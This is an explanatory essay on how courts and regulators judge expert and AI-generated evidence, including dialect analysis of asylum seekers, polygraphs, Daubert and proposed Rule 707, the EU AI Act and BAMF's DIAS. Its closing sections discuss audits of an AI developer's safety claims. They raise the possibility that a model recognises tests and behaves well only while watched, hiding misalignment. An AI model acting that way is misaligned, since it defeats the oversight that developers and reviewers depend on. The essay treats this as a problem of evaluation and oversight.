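The report on KY relied on an 18-minute telephone conversation. According to the UK Supreme Court, the analyst who assessed it was born in Mogadishu, had done 476 analyses and had last visited Somalia in 1990. KY was born in 1988, so the analyst's direct experience of speech in Somalia ended when KY was about two. The finding could still be right, but a tribunal would want to know what more recent recordings the analyst had compared KY's speech with.

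In July 2009 a Scottish judge criticised KY's report, partly on the basis of the 2004 Guidelines, and ordered that her case be reconsidered without it. Before her case was reconsidered, the tribunal published its guidance in RB. The judge who then heard KY's and MN's appeals treated that guidance as decisive, writing that KY was "caught by that judgment" and that RB was binding in MN's case. Scotland's highest civil court overturned both decisions in 2013, and the Home Office appealed.

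The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Home Office's appeals in May 2014. One of the two reasons Lord Carnwath gave in his judgment was that Sprakab's staff had assessed how well MN and KY knew their home areas without showing any expertise in the subject. The government had conceded this, but argued that the linguistic findings could stand without those opinions. Lord Carnwath disagreed, because the earlier judges had relied on each report as a whole. He added that the remark about KY's knowledge sounding rehearsed was an advocate's comment, and would have been improper even from an expert on Somalia.

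The other reason was the use of RB. Guidance of this kind is persuasive, but it doesn't bind later judges on the facts, and these cases differed from RB's. They concerned a different dialect, and MN and KY were entitled to an answer to serious questions about how the analysts could place it in Kenya with such certainty. KY won outright because the Home Office had no other evidence against her. MN's case went back to the tribunal, and neither result established where the person had grown up.

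Lord Carnwath also corrected the guidance. He thought its sentence about "little more" encouraged judges to prejudge cases, and that they should consider the strength of an expert's reasoning rather than the expert's confidence. He accepted anonymous analysts in principle, since Sprakab had disclosed their qualifications and the tribunal could obtain their names. But he wanted tribunals to check in each case that anonymity was justified and did not harm the applicant.

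### Did either court ask for an error rate?

Neither the tribunal in RB nor the UK Supreme Court required Sprakab to show how often its analysts were wrong. In RB, the tribunal heard that the firm's database of recordings was not open to peer review, and that the manager believed the database was accurate. The tribunal reasoned that having several employees check one another reduced the risk of error. The Supreme Court held that the findings in RB were enough to show acceptable expertise and method, unless the evidence in a particular case suggested otherwise.

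It did ask for better explanations. Tribunals should be able to see the data behind a claim that a pronunciation belongs to one country and not another. This would expose some mistakes, such as Verified's use of a speaker from Turkey as evidence of what Syrians say. But an analyst can give clear reasons and still be wrong, and a tribunal that reads only the reasons will not learn how often that happens.

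Lord Carnwath also suggested that tribunals consider requiring a firm to disclose every occasion on which a court had rejected an analyst's conclusions. Each analyst would have to keep the same code number so that all of these rejections could be linked to the same person. This is the closest the judgment comes to a track record, but selective verification would distort it because most reports never reach a court.

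The judgment still allows tribunals to demand more. The government did not dispute that it must prove the worth of the expert evidence it uses against an applicant, and it cannot simply hand over the recording and leave the applicant to find another expert. A tribunal could reasonably decide that this proof must include how the method performed on speakers of known origin.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

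American courts have been more willing to ask about error rates. Their rules for scientific evidence began with a case about a lie detector, *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify that his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the testimony, holding that a scientific method must first gain general acceptance in its field. Some states, including New York, still use this test.

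Frye tests whether a method is generally accepted in its field, which doesn't show whether it makes fewer mistakes than another method. The result depends on who belongs to the field. If the field is academic linguistics, the endorsement of the 2004 Guidelines by 11 professional associations counts against reports written by native speakers without a linguistics degree. If it is the agencies that do language analysis, their method is generally accepted almost by definition.

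In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. It told judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out
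- whether experts in the field generally accept it

Judges do not have to be satisfied on every point, and the court set no maximum error rate. In 1999 it extended the approach to experts who rely on technical skill or experience, which would include native-speaker analysts.

A "known" error rate may still be very imprecise, as with the IND's eight correct rejections out of eight. If a firm's analysts accept all 20 truthful speakers in a test, their actual false positive rate could still be about 14%, so a judge needs the sample size as well as the percentage.

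Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, be based on enough facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The judiciary amended the rule in 2023 to state that whoever offers the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. According to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the judiciary made this change because many courts had been treating doubts about reliability as a question of weight for the jury, when the judge should have first decided whether to admit the evidence.

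"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, so a method does not qualify just by being right 51% of the time. In its note to the 2023 amendment, the committee also says that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. A Sprakab report that places someone in Kenya "with certainty" would have trouble meeting either standard.

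These rules would not protect most asylum seekers, however, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind American immigration judges. As in Britain, an immigration judge can admit a weak report and decide how much to believe it.

### The polygraph in Scheffer

Edward Scheffer was an airman who worked undercover on drug investigations. In 1992 he took a polygraph test, and the examiner reported no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. His urine then tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial he wanted to use the test result in his defence, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence.

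In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a ban on polygraph evidence in courts-martial. It found no consensus that the polygraph was reliable, and cited experts' estimates of its accuracy that ranged from 87% to no better than a coin toss. If the polygraph were right 87% of the time for both liars and truthful people, a truthful person would be 6.7 times as likely as a liar to pass (0.87 / 0.13), and Scheffer's passing result would be substantial evidence that he was truthful. At 50%, it would be no evidence of that.

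Four of the eight justices in the majority also reasoned that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, and that jurors might defer to a lie detector instead of doing it. This objection would apply even to an accurate machine. The other four did not join that part of the opinion and doubted that a complete ban was wise. Lord Carnwath objected to Sprakab's remarks about KY on similar grounds, holding that a language expert should not give an opinion on an applicant's general credibility. An expert who reports only on dialect stays within that limit, even if the finding makes the applicant look dishonest.

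The dissenting justice pointed out that the government itself relied heavily on polygraphs to screen its staff. The government's position was consistent, because a result too weak for a trial can still justify an investigation. But an agency's routine use of a tool, including BAMF's use of DIAS, isn't evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not cover a computer's conclusion presented without an expert. For example, law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

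A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. (It is unrelated to the military Rule 707 in Scheffer's case.) Under the proposal, machine output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702. The committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). According to Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that unexplained AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials.

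The committee then narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note is the most detailed official list so far of what a court should ask about such a tool:

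- Do the training data represent the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce its output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?
- Has the other side learned enough about how and why it works?

Asking what data DIAS was trained on would reveal that BAMF's list of dialects has no group for the Arabic of Sudan or Chad. Asking whether the test conditions were similar to those of actual use would be just as important for an AI lie detector tested on trivia and then used to judge a model's statements about its own aims.

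The draft note also covers systems that nobody can explain. A judge should normally exclude their output, but the party offering it may overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the system learned and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it makes few errors. This is a reasonable compromise, because if a probe had a low error rate on similar cases, a court could learn more from that than from an explanation of its arithmetic. However, the note doesn't specify how low the rate must be, and most of the necessary studies of these tools do not exist.

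Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its revised draft for comment yet. The law firm Proskauer reports that the supervising committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. The revised version would need a new round of public comment. On the usual timetable, even a draft published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

The proposed rule may never be adopted. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Bellin goes further, writing in an abstract that the proposed rule did not survive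 public comment. That is true of the version the committee published in 2025, but the revised version remained under study.

Bellin would instead use hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. An expert can answer questions about a program only if somebody has tested it well enough to supply the answers.

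### The EU's AI Act

The EU has tried to control these tools before their results reach a judge. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, meaning they are legal but come with special duties. These uses include systems that police, border or asylum authorities use as polygraphs or similar tools. They also include systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. An automated interview like iBorderCtrl's would fall into the first category, and DIAS appears to fall into the second.

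BAMF might still argue that DIAS is exempt, because the Act excludes a system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk to people's rights, unless it profiles them. DIAS is used before the hearing, and BAMF describes it as an aid. But BAMF can't say precisely how the result affects the final decision, so it would struggle to show that the risk is insignificant.

The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that sufficiently represent the people it will assess. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. Staff who oversee it must be able to understand its limits and must be aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could meet the duty to state accuracy by reporting agreement with expert labels, as BAMF does, unless regulators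 insist on a more informative measure.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. DIAS may have until August 2030, by which time BAMF will have used it for 13 years. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems already in use before the duties begin are largely exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

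The Act doesn't cover language analysis done by people, because it isn't AI. An office could therefore avoid the new duties by replacing its software with analysts whose error rates are even less well documented. The distinction makes little sense to an applicant, because a wrong report does the same harm whether a person or software produced it.

### Challenging a DIAS result

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court. According to Verfassungsblog, the DIAS software puts this right under pressure. Applicants can dispute a result at the hearing and offer other evidence, but they can't find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision. A researcher who asked BAMF about this under Germany's freedom-of-information law received short and evasive answers.

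The British safeguard of handing over the recording would help less with DIAS. When a person has done the analysis, another linguist can listen to the same recording and check whether the speaker said *miš*. An outside expert can also listen to a DIAS recording and give an opinion on the dialect, but can't rerun the software, which is a licensed commercial product, or see why it classified the speech as Gulf rather than Levantine Arabic. To test the result, the applicant's side would need to know which version of the software BAMF used and how often it misclassifies one of those dialects as the other. Ideally, they could also run other recordings through it.

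In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a comparable system, the automated screening of air passengers' booking data. The court noted that human reviewers had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches, which means the predictive value was at most 17%. The judges allowed the screening to continue but required a person to review each match. They ruled out systems that change their own criteria by machine learning, and observed that if nobody can understand why a program flagged someone, that person may lose the right to an effective remedy.

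That judgment would not automatically prohibit DIAS, because it interprets a different law and BAMF's software compares speech with models built beforehand. But it shows that a court can consider an error figure when it has one. Officials checked every match from the passenger screening, so they could count the false ones, but BAMF gives a full expert analysis to very few of the people whom DIAS contradicts.

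In 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court also limited BAMF's use of phone data to identify applicants. It ruled that BAMF had acted unlawfully when it read data from an Afghan woman's phone as she registered, without properly considering the documents and other information it already had. The ruling concerned whether BAMF was allowed to read the phone, so even a perfectly accurate analysis would have been unlawful if BAMF didn't need it. An applicant with other evidence of origin could similarly challenge DIAS by arguing that a recording was unnecessary.

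No court cases on DIAS were pending in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. This doesn't show that the software works well, because people normally appeal against the refusal of asylum rather than the software, and a court can decide such an appeal on other grounds. An applicant who doesn't know how much DIAS mattered also has little reason to focus the appeal on it.

### Outside review of an AI developer's claims

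Courts have no established procedure for deciding whether a language model is lying about its aims. The nearest equivalent is an outside review of a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about the danger of its models acting against the company's intentions. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unnoticed by the company, is "very unlikely".

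Four arguments support that claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. According to the headings, each argument makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to conclude "very unlikely" is sound if they can fail independently. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the current tests and the company's reading of its earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

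METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

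That last doubt limits how reassuring the conclusion can be. As with any detector, a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have given it even when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being high-risk and that an assessment concludes "low" for 95% of low-risk models. If it also concludes "low" for 60% of high-risk models, a "low" result reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 6.6%. If it concludes "low" for just 5% of them, the chance falls to 0.6%.

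The terms of the review would also look odd in court. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any text but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions. Still, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

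METR had more access for its next assessments, which concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. This time METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

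The arrangement resembles the one for Sprakab's anonymous analysts, in which the tribunal could see information that the applicant could not. Both kinds of secrecy are for serious reasons. But a tribunal can disregard a report that the government won't properly support, and the government then risks losing the case, whereas METR can only publish its criticism.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a partial exception, since a reviewer can accept one and reject another, but they have no measured error rate. A developer could measure one by testing its auditors on a mixture of ordinary models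 and model organisms deliberately given a harmful aim.

### What evidence would meet each demand

Courts and regulators mostly state their demands in general terms, such as reliability or a fair chance to respond. The table lists validation evidence that could satisfy each demand. Some demands are legally binding and others are only proposals.

| Demand | Source | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
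| Explain why a speech feature points to one place | UK Supreme Court in MN and KY | Counts of the feature in recent recordings of people known to come from each side of the border |
| Stay within the expert's field | UK Supreme Court in MN and KY | Separate accuracy tests for judging language and judging country knowledge, with different assessors |
| Let the other side challenge the result | RB; Article 47 of the EU Charter | The recording, the full scores and the software version, with access for an outside expert to rerun the test |
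| General acceptance | Frye | Repeated tests by researchers who neither sell nor use the tool |
| Known or potential error rate | Daubert | Sensitivity and specificity on cases with ground truth, with sample sizes and margins of error |
| Reliable application to this case | Rule 702 | Error rates for similar subjects, such as Syrians who spent their teens in Egypt, or models lying about their own aims |
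| Validation in similar circumstances | Revised draft of Rule 707, in Furman | A blind test on ordinary cases, including people whose dialect the software has no group for |
| Stated accuracy and human oversight | EU AI Act | Published error rates for each dialect and group, and an experiment on how officers' decisions change when they see a wrong result |
| Outside review of a safety claim | No binding standard; METR's reviews are the nearest example | The share of models with a known hidden aim that the reviewers find, and the share of ordinary models they wrongly accuse |
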